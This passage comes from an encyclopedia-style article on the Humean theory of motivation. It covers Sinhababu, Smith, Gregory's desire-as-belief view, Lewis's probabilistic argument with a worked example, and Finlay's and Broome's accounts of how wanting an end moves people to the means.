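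Sinhababu later made the second claim more exact. Reasoning creates a desire for M if and only if it combines a desire for E with the belief that M would make E more probable. It removes the desire for M if and only if it removes such a combination. If the traveller at the drinks machine sees an "out of order" sign, she stops believing that a coin would make a drink more likely, and so loses her desire to insert it. King, in a symposium on this theory, asks how a desire and a belief combine, since someone could have both without ever connecting them.

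In his dissertation Sinhababu expresses what the two claims together imply about belief in a formula:

∀x (Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx))

Here Bx means that x is a belief, Cx that x can cause action by itself, and Rx that x can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. According to the formula, no belief can do either. Smith's argument, if it worked, would show that beliefs can't cause action by themselves. But on his view a belief can still lead to action by first producing a desire, and the second half of the formula rules this out.

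### Acting from duty

People often say they did something because they had to, not because they wanted to. Sinhababu imagines a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers in the morning. As he sits down to mark them, some friends invite him to a party. He stays and marks the papers. A Humean could just say that his desire to keep his promise was stronger, but Sinhababu admits that this would not explain why acting from duty feels so different from doing what one likes.

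Sinhababu explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A positive desire, such as the desire for a good meal, brings delight when we expect to satisfy it and disappointment when we don't. An aversion, such as the desire not to miss a flight, brings relief in the first case and anxiety in the second. In ordinary speech, "want" often covers only positive desires. On Sinhababu's account, the teacher wants to go to the party in this narrow sense, but he also has an aversion to breaking his promise. This is why the party seems exciting and he dreads facing his students without their papers. When he says that he doesn't want to mark the papers, he means that he has no positive desire to mark them.

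Another teacher might never seriously consider leaving the papers unmarked. He feels the pull of the party much more strongly than any concern about his promise, yet he marks the papers. To explain this, Sinhababu relies on Hume's observation that a vivid image of something intensifies desires about it. Hume's example is the Athenian general Themistocles, who secretly planned to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians had one trusted man, Aristides, hear the plan. He told them only that it would be very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted against it. Hume thought that they might have chosen differently if they could have pictured the burning ships and their command of the sea, because "advantage" is too abstract an idea to excite anyone.

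Obligation is also abstract, and a reliable teacher doesn't spend time imagining letting his students down. His aversion to doing so can therefore be strong enough to decide what he does even though he hardly feels it. Sinhababu compares him to a man who is offered 100 dollars to jump from a fourth-floor window. The man refuses at once, without fear, because he never considers jumping seriously enough to imagine the fall. If the offer were instead 100 million dollars to a medical charity, he might have to think about jumping, and then he would be afraid.

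Sinhababu's opponents can explain the teacher's behaviour by saying that his belief that he ought to keep his promise moves him directly. Sinhababu replies that they will need aversions anyway. Someone who moves away from a swarm of bees feels anxious, not disappointed, and no moral belief explains this. Everyone must therefore accept that aversions exist, and an aversion would also explain the teacher's feelings, so Sinhababu sees no need for a second source of motivation.

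This reply works better for his first claim than for his second. An opponent like Nagel can agree that the teacher has an aversion to breaking his promise but say that his belief about what he owes his students produced it. The aversion would feel the same, so we can't tell from the teacher's feelings where it came from. Sinhababu has to rely on simplicity here. Both sides agree that hunger, thirst and lust are desires that reasoning did not create, but there is no equally uncontroversial example of reasoning that produces a desire from beliefs alone.

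The theory also risks fitting any feelings whatever, since anxiety counts as evidence of an aversion, and calm as evidence of an aversion without vivid images. But Sinhababu does predict that if the calm teacher pictures his students' disappointed faces, he should begin to feel anxious. Sinhababu would find it hard to explain a person who reliably kept promises but felt nothing of this kind however vividly he imagined breaking them. In a review of *Humean Nature*, the book in which Sinhababu develops the theory at length, a fellow "neo-Humean" judges that some of his explanations succeed and others fail.

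### Which motivated desires a Humean must reject

Most motivated desires are no problem for a Humean. The traveller's desire to insert a coin and the law-school candidate's desire to take the entrance test come from reasoning that starts with a desire. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood uses Nagel's terms to state the Humean claim that every motivated desire has some further desire in its history. Sinhababu regards this as equivalent to his own second claim, as long as "motivated" means "produced by reasoning".

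The disputed cases are like that of the woman who reads about a famine and comes to want the people there fed. Sinhababu discusses a similar example from *Impartial Reason* (1983) by the American philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta has grown up in comfort and knows only vaguely that other people suffer. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who have low wages and lung disease and whose employers use violence to keep out unions. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her vivid awareness of the workers' suffering could produce her desire to help without any earlier desire to relieve suffering. He asks why she never thought about suffering before if she already had such a desire.

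Sinhababu answers that a strong desire can go unnoticed for a long time. He wants his mother to be safe, but he rarely thinks about it because he has no reason to believe she is in danger. Roberta had likewise been sheltered from anything that would bring her concern for others to mind. He takes her shock as evidence that the concern was already there, since people are typically dismayed to learn that the world is worse than they wanted. He also imagines Pinkerton, who sees the same film and pictures the workers' lives just as clearly, but despises them and would like a job helping the company break the union. The film gives Roberta and Pinkerton the same information, so Sinhababu explains the difference between them by what they already wanted.

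Pinkerton's case shows that this information doesn't make everyone want to help. Nagel could accept this and say that Pinkerton fails to respond to a reason, just as a person can fail to draw an obvious conclusion from her beliefs. Roberta's shock is also weaker evidence than Sinhababu suggests, since a belief that the workers are being wronged might cause both the shock and the desire to help. Sinhababu considers this explanation and again replies that his own is simpler, because it uses only the kind of motivation that everyone accepts in the case of hunger.

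Sinhababu's theory therefore rules out desires that someone reaches by reasoning from beliefs alone. The second claim is about reasoning, so it allows beliefs to change desires in other ways, such as by association. A baby who comes to want its mother's presence through reward learning is not a counterexample either, because it has not reasoned its way to this desire.

The theory also leaves open whether reason requires people to have certain desires. Wedgwood's version of Humeanism adds that all motivation ultimately comes from unmotivated desires that reason does not require us to have. Sinhababu omits this claim because he thinks a theory of how people are motivated should not depend on what rationality demands of them. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith describes a position compatible with the theory. Its defender agrees that a belief about how to help someone can produce a desire only with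 the aid of a background desire, but holds that every fully rational person has the right one, a desire to promote the satisfaction of everyone's desires.

Smith applies the two approaches to Nagel's example of a man who realises that his heel is on someone's gouty toe and comes to want to move it. One rationalist will say that the realisation produced this desire by itself, and another that it needed the help of a desire that every rational person has. Smith thinks our ordinary ways of explaining people's behaviour are too unsystematic to favour either explanation. The second is compatible with both of Sinhababu's claims, and it still implies that someone who knew he was causing the pain and didn't care would be irrational.

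## Whether a belief about reasons can be, or create, a desire

Roberta and Pinkerton have the same beliefs about the textile workers' wages and lung disease, yet only Roberta wants to help. It is harder to imagine someone who believes that she *ought* to help, or that she has good reason to, but doesn't want to. Opponents of the Humean theory have made two different claims about such beliefs. One is that the belief can cause a new desire, or make it reasonable to form one. The other is that the belief is the desire. Both claims can't be true of the same belief and desire, because a state can't create itself.

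### From "I ought to" to wanting to

Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, asks whether it can be reasonable to move straight from believing "I ought to do this" to wanting, intending or doing it. His question is about the move itself, which can be reasonable even when the starting beliefs are not. Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, can reasonably conclude that q. If q is absurd, the fault lies in her starting beliefs. But if she concludes that q from p and "if q then p", the move is at fault. Gibbons reads the Humean theory as saying that any move from beliefs alone to a desire or an action is at fault in this way, so one reasonable move of this kind would refute the theory. He considers only beliefs about what is rationally required, and leaves open whether morality requires the same things.

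Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and takes an umbrella. Gibbons thinks that moving from this belief to this action is at least as acceptable as the rule "If it's raining, take an umbrella", and that the rule is at least as acceptable as the statement "If it's raining, you ought to take an umbrella". Whether she should accept the move, the rule or the statement depends on whether she minds getting wet. If she starts instead from the belief that she ought to take an umbrella, the rule becomes "If you ought to take an umbrella, take one", and the statement becomes "If you ought to take an umbrella, you ought to take an umbrella". The statement is now a tautology, so she should accept it whatever she wants. Gibbons concludes that moving from this belief to taking an umbrella is also reasonable whatever she wants.

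A Humean can question the step from the tautology to the rule. In the rain example, the statement and the rule go together because both depend on the woman's wish to stay dry. The tautology does not depend on a wish, but it also gives no instruction, and a person who never does what she ought to do can still accept it.

Gibbons has another argument that doesn't need the tautology. He claims that anyone who does something intentionally is committed to its being reasonable. If I kick you in the shins on purpose, I act on some reason for kicking you, and by acting on it I endorse it. Anyone who believes something is likewise committed to its being true. So if a woman believes that she ought to take an umbrella and deliberately leaves it behind, she is committed both to this being reasonable and to its being unreasonable. She can escape the contradiction by taking the umbrella or by giving up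 the belief. If she ought to have the belief, her only remaining option is to take the umbrella.

This is a good account of what is wrong with the woman who leaves the umbrella behind, but it does not refute Sinhababu, whose theory is about what reasoning does in human beings. He can agree that she is unreasonable. When another woman takes her umbrella because she thinks she ought to, he can say that an aversion to being unreasonable helped move her. Gibbons remarks that, as far as we can tell from the armchair, no such desire has to be among the causes. But we can't rule one out from the armchair either.

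### What a person would want if she were rational

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith proposes a way the belief might produce the desire. On his view, to believe that helping is desirable is roughly to believe that one would want to help if one's desires were immune to reasoned criticism. A person's desires meet this standard if, among other things, she has no false beliefs about means, she has vividly imagined what she wants, and her desires form a coherent and unified set. If she believes she would want to help under these conditions but has no desire to help now, Smith counts the mismatch as incoherence. If she is rational, she will tend to remove it, either by coming to want to help or by changing her mind about what she would want.

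The improved version of the woman is an adviser, not a model to copy. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines a man who cares only about having pleasure and avoiding pain. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than the chocolate in front of him, and his ideal self would simply eat the apple. But the man can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself. If the pinch would hurt enough, his ideal self would want him to eat the chocolate.

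Sinhababu, who rejects Smith's account, could say that the woman also wants to be rational, and that this desire explains the change. Smith discusses a man who pinches himself, and says that the pinch might come from a desire to be rational or might be a reflex set off by his belief that he is irrational. In the second case, a belief leads through pain to a new desire, without any desire to be rational. Sinhababu's theory allows for this, since a reflex is not reasoning. Smith thinks that how people control themselves is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from one person to another.

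Smith has also given up his original claim that something is desirable only if every possible being whose desires were immune to criticism would want it. He had thought that otherwise, what was desirable would depend on the desires people happened to start with. He had expected argument to lead reasoners to agree over time, as religious thinking declined and people became better at critical thinking.

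In 2024 Smith calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger, a utilitarian, and Shcanlon, who thinks that morality rests on a kind of contract. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds to reject them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. We couldn't say which of them started from credible premises without already knowing what is desirable. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith had blamed such disagreements on arrogance or group-think, but he now concedes that he couldn't say what counts as either without assuming an answer to the question of what is desirable.

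Smith's new argument begins from what it is to be a good agent, where "good" means good of its kind, as a good parasite is one that succeeds in living off its host. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do. Her own later desires or other people might get in her way. She is safest from both if all agents want everyone to be able to learn how to satisfy their desires and to satisfy them, and want not to interfere with one another. Smith therefore proposes that anyone who lacks these desires is open to criticism. He postpones the task of showing that this is the best conception of an ideal agent.

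The revision changes Smith's account of which desires a rational person would have, but a woman who believes that she would want to help if she were rational, and doesn't want to, is still incoherent. The new argument does little to show that beliefs create desires, because it makes certain desires part of being an ideal agent, which a Humean about motivation can accept.

### Gregory's view that the belief is the desire

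In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Alex Gregory argues that to want something is just to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. He compares desire to disbelief. To disbelieve that it will rain is just to believe that it won't, so disbelief is not a separate attitude from belief. In the same way, a man who has lost his scarf and believes that he has a reason to buy another thereby wants to buy one. The man need not think that he has *most* reason to buy it, because people want many things that they decide against.

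According to a review in the journal *Mind*, Gregory's *Desire as Belief* makes two main arguments. The first combines the Humean claim that only desires motivate with the claim that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate. If both are true, those beliefs must be desires. Like Sinhababu, Gregory wants a single source of motivation, but he gets it by identifying some beliefs with desires.

The other argument concerns rational action. Suppose Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, although both would enjoy one equally. It seems more rational for Vernon to get one than for Jordan. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory points out that the action-based theory of desire does not explain this. A woman may be disposed both to pursue adventure and to squint in bright light, but her disposition to squint doesn't by itself make squinting rational. If Vernon's desire is a belief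 that he has a reason to get a milkshake, we can see why getting one makes sense from his point of view.

If Gregory is right, then Sinhababu is right that action always needs a desire, but wrong that reasoning cannot create a desire from beliefs alone. Reasoning can lead from beliefs about a famine to the belief that one has a reason to help, and on Gregory's view this belief is a desire.

Thirst and hunger seem to be obvious counterexamples, since people feel them whatever they believe. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017), Gregory answers by separating the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and someone who eats out of politeness may want to eat without feeling hungry. Gregory agrees that the feeling just arises, but says that a hungry person usually takes it to be a reason to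 eat, and that this belief is her desire to eat. The desire could still be unmotivated in Nagel's sense, because people form many beliefs without reasoning.

### Animals, listless people and stubborn desires

A cat seems to want milk, but it is doubtful that a cat has beliefs about what it has reason to do. Gregory offers two replies in his 2017 paper. The generous reply is that a cat has a minimal grasp of the idea of a reason, just as it can want milk without knowing that milk comes from mammals. The stingy reply is that cats have drives, not desires, and that a theory of desire needn't cover everything we say "wants" something, since we also say that a car doesn't want to start. He suggests that the generous reply may suit chimpanzees and the stingy reply may suit salmon.

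In the book, Gregory says that a state counts as a belief about reasons if it plays the right role, which is to respond to beliefs about means and about what is good, and to lead to motivation and further beliefs about reasons. Many animals have states that only approximate this role, so they have something like desires. This position is consistent, but its drawback is that a baby who wants its mother's presence may also have only something like a desire for it, since Gregory says his remarks about animals could plausibly apply to very young children. On the action-based theory, babies, cats and adults all want things in the same sense.

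Listless people seem to have the belief without the desire. Gregory's book discusses a soldier who judges that he has most reason to charge the enemy lines but has no motivation to do it. Depressed people are often in a similar state. Gregory distinguishes being motivated to do something from wanting to do it, and says that desire stands to motivation "as beer stands to inebriation". Beer can make people drunk, but it doesn't always. His example is Sally, a smoker who knows that she has very good reasons to quit but keeps smoking. She would surely say she would prefer to stop, which is why her situation is frustrating. She wants to quit, but her desire doesn't motivate her enough.

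This is convincing for Sally, who is unhappy about smoking, but less convincing for someone so depressed that she no longer minds what she fails to do. Gregory has to say that she still wants to visit her mother because she still believes she has a reason to. But if a desire can exist without moving or troubling her, it is hard to find evidence for it apart from the belief.

The *Mind* review also describes Kunal, who is exhausted and says that he doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but will go because he has most reason to. Gregory's treatment of a woman with bad teeth suggests a reply. She insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, but may then tell a taxi driver, "I want to go to the dentist please." She doesn't want the pain, but all things considered she wants to go. The reviewer suggests instead that "want" has a broad sense, which covers anything that moves us toward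 a goal, and a narrower one. If so, Kunal's remark may be true in the narrower sense, and his belief mainly moves him, rather than a desire in that sense.

Gregory also draws support from how desires respond to evidence. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, illustrates this with a woman who wants a coffee, remembers it would be her third before noon, infers it would make her feel sick, and stops wanting it. A belief that she had a reason to drink it would change in the same way. McCormack objects that Gregory overestimates how closely desires follow evidence, and that his view implies we are systematically mistaken to treat beliefs and desires differently.

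Gregory answers that beliefs can also persist after we reject them, so if desires are beliefs, they can too. In *Alex Gregory's "Desire as Belief"* (2021), a short article about the book, he describes someone who gave up a Wednesday yoga class after many years and still finds herself thinking that she has yoga on Wednesday. Another person judges that planes are perfectly safe but still checks whether the wings look wobbly.

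McCormack prefers the view that a desire is something like a perception, in which the desired thing appears good. Such appearances can respond to evidence indirectly. When the woman learns that the coffee would make her feel sick, she thinks of it differently, and it stops looking good to her. Gregory objects that appearances are never irrational, whereas desires can be. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal is not irrational. But a person's preferences are irrational if they are circular, as when she prefers taking the train to a conference over flying, flying over staying at home, and staying at home over taking the train.

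The reviewer's best counterexample to Gregory's view is a man who has been working in the sun and sees a vat of red paint. It reminds him of a strawberry smoothie, and he feels strongly drawn to drink it, though he knows it is paint and is convinced he has no reason to drink it. If this inclination is a desire, then on Gregory's view the man also believes he has a strong reason to drink the paint. People can hold inconsistent beliefs, as the yoga example shows, but it seems harsh to accuse the man of such a blatant contradiction just because the paint looks delicious. Gregory could deny that the inclination is a desire, and the reviewer concedes that this may be defensible if Gregory's objections to the perceptual view succeed.

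### Lewis's argument from learning

These objections concern whether a belief about reasons and a desire always go together. The American philosopher David Lewis tested a more exact claim about how strong the desire should be, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and a sequel in 1996. The claim is that a rational person wants something exactly to the extent that she believes it to be good:

V(A) = C(A°)

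Here V(A) is how much she values A's being true, C is her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and A° is the proposition that A is good. V(A) is 1 if she is certain that A is good and 0 if she is certain that it isn't.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain the simpler argument that Lewis gave in 1996. Suppose the person learns that A is true. According to the equation, she should now value A at C(A°|A), her probability that A is good given that A is true. But Lewis assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A, because she was already considering what it would be like for A to be true. It follows that

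C(A°|A) = C(A°)

The equation therefore requires "A is good" to be independent of A, so that learning whether A is true does not change an agent's confidence that A is good. Lewis showed that even if the two are independent at first, they can stop being independent when the agent learns something else.

Suppose a town council has been considering a bridge, and let A be "the council has approved the bridge". A resident doesn't know whether the council has approved it or whether approving it is good. The table lists her probabilities before and after she receives some news.

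| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and approval is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Approved, and approval is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Not approved, and approval would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Not approved, and approval would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

At first, her probability that approval is good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Her probability that approval is good given that the council has approved the bridge is also 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5). She then learns that the council has removed from its list every bad proposal it had not already approved, and that the bridge is still on the list. This rules out the last possibility, so she divides the other three probabilities by 0.8 to make them add up to 1 again. Her probability that approval is good rises to 0.75, but her probability that it is good given approval is still 0.6 (0.375 ÷ 0.625).

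The equation now requires her to value approval at 0.75. But she has only ruled out one way in which the council might not have approved the bridge. If the council did approve it, the approval is no more likely to be good than before. If she then learned that the council had approved it, the equation would require her to lower the value to 0.6. Lewis concluded that a person can't both keep to the equation and learn from evidence in the standard way, so he rejected the equation.

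Hájek and Pettit note that replacing equality with near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because learning can push the two sides far apart. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that switching to a decision theory that values acts for what they would bring about, rather than for what they are evidence of, is no easy fix either.

### Changing the equation, or the meaning of "good"

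In 1989 the philosopher Huw Price proposed that the strength of a desire for A should equal the probability that A is good *given A*, or V(A) = C(A°|A). On this proposal, the resident values approval at 0.6 both before and after the news, so the problem disappears.

In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. He did not try to refute this view, but said it was not the anti-Humeanism he had in mind, since it implies that all rational people ultimately want the same thing. He had meant to test a milder view, on which a person's beliefs about the good fix her desires, but equally rational and well-informed people can want different things. Campbell thinks Price can keep the milder view by letting G differ from person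 to person. A Humean may then ask why two people with the same evidence have different standards of goodness, and whether such a standard is anything more than a desire.

Campbell also claims that Lewis's argument is unsound. He derives from Lewis's equation that the probability of A° must always equal the probability, given A, that something good happens. He infers that Lewis was not entitled to treat A and A° as separate propositions with probabilities like those in the table. But any two propositions divide the possibilities into four combinations, even if some are empty. Campbell may only have found another reason to doubt that any single proposition could do what A° has to do. He acknowledges that Lewis could argue this from his own earlier work, which Campbell considers controversial.

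Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation but allow a sentence containing "good" to express different propositions depending on the person's state of mind. On one theory, "approval is good" means "I am in favour of approval". What this sentence expresses depends on who says it and may change when the speaker learns something. After the resident hears the news, 0.75 is the probability of the proposition that her words expressed before. If they now express a different proposition, its probability may be 0.6, and the equation may still hold. Hájek and Pettit find the same flexibility in theories on which the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own probabilities. New evidence changes those probabilities, so it can change what "right" refers to.

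Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition whenever a person's mind changes, we can nearly always find one with the required probability, but nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories of "good" and "right" limit the choice, but they show only that the equation might survive on these theories. The theory on which "good" reports the speaker's attitude also has a familiar difficulty. If I say the bridge is good and you deny it, we are each describing ourselves, so we don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think such talk could still be useful among people who assume they are alike, because a difference in attitude would then suggest that someone had made a mistake.

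### Whether the result affects Gregory

Gregory set Lewis's argument aside in his 2017 paper, and his theory doesn't commit him to Lewis's equation. He takes the strength of a desire to depend on how weighty the person believes her reason to be, whereas Lewis's equation makes it depend on how confident she is that the thing is good. Suppose a woman is certain that a walk would be slightly good, with a value of 1. She thinks a concert is equally likely to be wonderful, with a value of 10, or worth nothing. She is twice as confident that the walk would be good, but she may reasonably have a stronger desire to go to the concert, since its expected value is 5.

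Broome (1991) generalizes this point in *Desire, belief and expectation*. He holds that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness, not the probability that they are good, and he thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. His principle is consistent with decision theory. In the bridge case it gives 0.6 before and after the news, because the resident works out the expected goodness of approval by supposing that the council has approved the bridge.

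*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) challenges Lewis's assumption that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged, arguing that this assumption conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory he used. Without relying on the assumption, the paper still refutes every version of the equation that allows only two levels of goodness. Versions with many levels can be consistent, as long as the propositions about value are not fixed once and for all.

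Lewis's result therefore doesn't refute Gregory's theory as he states it, but it raises a question about how the theory handles uncertainty. When the woman believes outright that she has a reason of a certain weight, Gregory can say that this belief is her desire. In the concert case, she has no such belief. She is half confident that her reason has great weight and half confident that it has none, and the strength of her desire depends on both. Gregory could identify the desire with a further belief, that the concert is worth a certain amount given the odds. Or he could identify it with her degrees of belief taken together, but then the desire would no longer be a belief in any one proposition.

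## How wanting an end moves us to the means

Buying a drink from a machine seems to be the easiest case for the Humean to explain, because the traveller is thirsty before she starts reasoning. Nagel grants that thirst can move someone to drink, but he thinks the Humean must still explain how the traveller's thirst combines with her beliefs about the machine to make her put a coin in the slot. If something other than desire has to combine them, reason already plays a part in buying a drink, and it may play a larger part in prudence and kindness.

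### Three simple answers and a regress

Finlay lists three answers that a Humean could readily give. Perhaps humans are built so that wanting a drink, together with a belief about the machine, moves them directly to insert the coin. Perhaps the desire and the belief first produce a desire to insert the coin, which then moves them. Or perhaps everyone has a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want. Finlay adds that natural selection would favour creatures with this standing desire, so we should not be surprised to have it.

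The standing desire seems to supply the link that Nagel found missing, but it threatens a regress. Suppose the traveller wants a drink, believes that a coin will get her one, and also wants to take the means to her ends. She now has two desires and a belief, and we can still ask how these combine to move her to use the coin. If the answer is that she also wants to take the means to satisfying her standing desire, we can ask how that desire combines with the rest, and so on without ever fully explaining why she uses the coin.

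A defender might say that inserting the coin is itself taking a means to the traveller's end, rather than a cause of her taking one, so no further desire is needed to link the two. This may stop the regress, but the defender thereby concedes that a desire and a belief can sometimes produce an action without another desire. In that case, her thirst and her belief about the machine might have produced the action without the standing desire.

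Nagel avoids the regress by treating the connection between means and ends as a principle of reasoning rather than a further desire. But he also writes that certain general desires embody our acceptance of such principles. *Nagel's Internalism* argues that this concedes too much to the Humean. If those desires lead us to accept the principles, the Humean is right. If accepting the principles consists in having the desires, then we did not reason our way to them, and an unmotivated desire is among the causes whenever we act on the principles.

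### The objection from deranged minds

Nagel mainly objects to explaining the traveller's behaviour by how human minds happen to work, since they might have worked differently. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who shares the objection, imagines a being who correctly works out the means to her ends but is not moved by them. We can also imagine a man who wants a drink, believes that the drinks machine is broken, and is moved by that belief to put coins in it.

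The traveller's action makes sense given what she wants and believes, but the action of the man at the broken machine makes no sense given his own desire and belief. If a thirsty person's interest in working machines were only a fact about human wiring, the man would differ from us only in being wired unusually. Nagel argues that if a bare psychological link can't make the man's behaviour intelligible, a similar link can't be what makes the traveller's intelligible.

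As Finlay understands the objection, people can see that taking the means is rational, and they sometimes act because they see it, but an explanation that mentions only wiring makes it an accident that they act rationally. The objection does not require a theory of motivation to explain *why* taking the means is rational. Nagel and Korsgaard conclude that people can respond directly to a requirement of reason, which Nagel thinks reason discovers and Korsgaard thinks it lays down.

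The American philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that a person's reason for acting is a desire paired with a belief, and Michael Smith developed the idea. On their account, anyone whom such a pair moves in the right way is acting for a reason. Finlay, although a Humean, objects that what explains an action need not count in favour of it. Metal fatigue may be the reason a plane crashed, but it does not count in favour of the crash. The traveller's desire and belief likewise explain why she inserted the coin, but what counted in favour of doing so, as she saw it, was that the machine would give her a drink. Finlay also notes that Smith sides with the rationalists in holding that practical reason, not the desire for the end, produces the desire for the means.

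### Causing an end and amounting to it

Finlay finds another of Davidson's ideas more useful. When Davidson flips a switch and turns on the light, he performs one action that can be described in two ways. If he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch would be turning it on, there is no second action that he must also become motivated to do.

This works because the means amounts to the end, and whether it does can depend on how we describe the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "end" may refer to the action of lighting a room or to the state of the room's being lit. Flipping the switch amounts to the action but only causes the state, and if the bulb has burned out, the room stays dark when he flips the switch.

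Inserting the coin causes the traveller to get a drink, so something further has to happen before she has it, whereas Pigden's filmgoer is already having her good time if she is enjoying the film. The two kinds of means also differ in whether their drawbacks affect the end. A dull half-hour in the film makes the filmgoer's good time worse, but having to hunt for a coin doesn't make the drink any worse.

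Many desires are not for actions. Finlay's examples include wanting the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team, to win the World Series. Nothing a fan does in the stands amounts to the team's winning, and at best he can help to cause it. Even someone who wants a watch in a shop window usually wants to have it, not to buy it. Davidson's account therefore leaves out most of the cases that puzzled Nagel, including the coin.

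### Finlay's reply

Finlay tries to close the gap for these cases by asking what wanting involves. Nagel and Korsgaard appear to accept that anyone who wants an end has some motivation towards it. They are puzzled by how the desire to drink moves someone to insert a coin, but not by how it moves her to drink. Finlay asks what someone motivated "towards an end" is motivated to do.

Someone who wants an end can't always be motivated to do the end itself. A father may want his children to be happy, but their being happy isn't something he can do. His desire isn't really to *make* them happy either, because it would be satisfied just as well if they became happy without him. Finlay concludes that if wanting involves motivation, it must be motivation to bring about the children's happiness in whatever way.

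To believe that something is a means to the children's happiness is to believe that it would bring about their happiness, or help to. So when the father is motivated to bring about their happiness, he is already motivated towards what he believes to be the means. On this account, motivation does not have to be transferred from the end to the means, so no separate principle of reason is needed.

Finlay thinks the coin example seems puzzling because of how we describe it. Described as pushing a small metal disc through a slot, the traveller's action has no obvious connection with thirst. But if asked what she is doing, she will probably say "getting a drink", and she is motivated to act under that description. Nagel also cannot say that desires need beliefs only when we take means to an end. Even swallowing a drink because one wants to depends on believing that there is liquid in one's mouth,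 since without any such belief, swallowing would be a reflex.

An obvious difficulty is that people want many things without doing anything about them. Finlay describes Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife, Libby, and keeps it secret all his life. He never flirts with her or tries to damage the marriage. But when he is offered a job abroad, the thought of being far from Libby briefly counts against taking it, before he recoils from that thought. Finlay treats this brief weighing as a small mental step towards protecting Jason's chances with her.

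Other mental steps include looking for a way to get something, checking whether it fits one's plans, working out means and forming an intention. Finlay holds that actively wanting something consists in such mental activity, aimed at furthering the end. A person who is asleep or thinking about something else may still have the desire, but only as a disposition to begin this activity. On this theory, a desire is not a mere by-product like the runner's victory, because the activity comes before any outward action and helps cause it.

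### Wanting an end and ignoring the means

If Finlay is right, the being Korsgaard describes is impossible. Someone who knows how to get a drink but doesn't take even a mental step towards getting one does not want a drink at that moment. The man at the broken machine may have some odd compulsion about coins, but the belief that the machine is broken can't direct a desire for a drink towards putting coins in it. The ordinary connection between wanting an end and being moved to the means seems uniquely fitting because it is part of what wanting is.

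Someone can want a drink and still not buy one. The traveller's only coins may be commemorative ones that she would rather keep. Finlay says that her desire may then persist only as keeping an eye out for another way to get a drink. But he describes the activity of wanting as progressive. Before she knows how to get a drink, she furthers her end by looking for a way. Once she has found a satisfactory way and nothing competes with it, more looking no longer furthers the end, and she has to use what she has found.

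A rationalist can object to this last step. Someone might search eagerly for a way to get a drink, find one, and then just stand there. Finlay has to say that her desire has lapsed or that something is blocking it. The rationalist will say that she still wants the drink and is failing to respond to a reason. Her searching is evidence that she wanted the drink a minute ago, but it doesn't show which description fits her now. Finlay's argument makes his own description coherent, but he admits that it depends on a theory that ties desire to motivation, which someone who thinks that desire is essentially a matter of pleasure need not accept.

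This account also conflicts with our ordinary thought that people who neglect the means to their ends are making a mistake. Finlay accepts this consequence in a companion paper, *Against All Reason*. He argues that a genuine rule of reason requiring people to take the means would have to be one that they could reasonably be expected to follow and that they could also break. He finds no version of the rule that meets both conditions, and concludes that there isn't one. On his view, only a person's particular desire for the end requires her to take the means.

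Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film that is showing for the last time. She can't do both, so she will neglect the means to one of these ends, which isn't irrational. But if she *intends* to finish the paper and goes to the film anyway, she is being irrational. So the failure that Nagel and Korsgaard have in mind may be a failure to carry out an intention.

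Intentions need not follow a person's view of what is worth doing. Way mentions a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. He seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means, even though he thinks he shouldn't have the end. Way takes the point from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who suggests in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* (2001) that explaining human action requires a capacity for self-determining choice as well as beliefs and desires. If choosing is a separate capacity, Finlay could be right about wanting and still have left out the capacity to which rational requirements apply.

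### Broome's account of reasoning to the means

John Broome builds his account around intention. In *Motivation* (2009), he starts from a scheme for explaining rational action that he thinks one could attribute to Nagel. He refines both the scheme and the idea of motivation step by step, and ends by explaining what reasoning contributes.

His earlier paper *Practical reasoning* (2002) describes the reasoning. Suppose the traveller intends to get a drink and believes that she will get one only if she inserts a coin. What she intends and what she believes can be written as an argument:

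I will get a drink.
I will get a drink only if I insert a coin.
So I will insert a coin.

The argument is valid. She takes the second line to be true in believing it, and she is set on making the first line true in intending it. When she reaches the last line, she is set on making that true as well. Her reasoning ends in an intention because reasoning alone can take her no further, and she still has to put the coin in.

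This lets Broome distinguish the traveller from the man at the broken machine. The traveller's argument is valid, but the man's is not, because "I will get a drink" and "this machine will not give me one" do not imply "I will feed this machine". The traveller does not need an additional desire to be logical, any more than someone who works out that the market is closed needs one. Broome can also allow that Korsgaard's being exists. She is irrational because she intends the end and believes that the means is necessary but does not intend the means, whereas Finlay would have to describe her differently.

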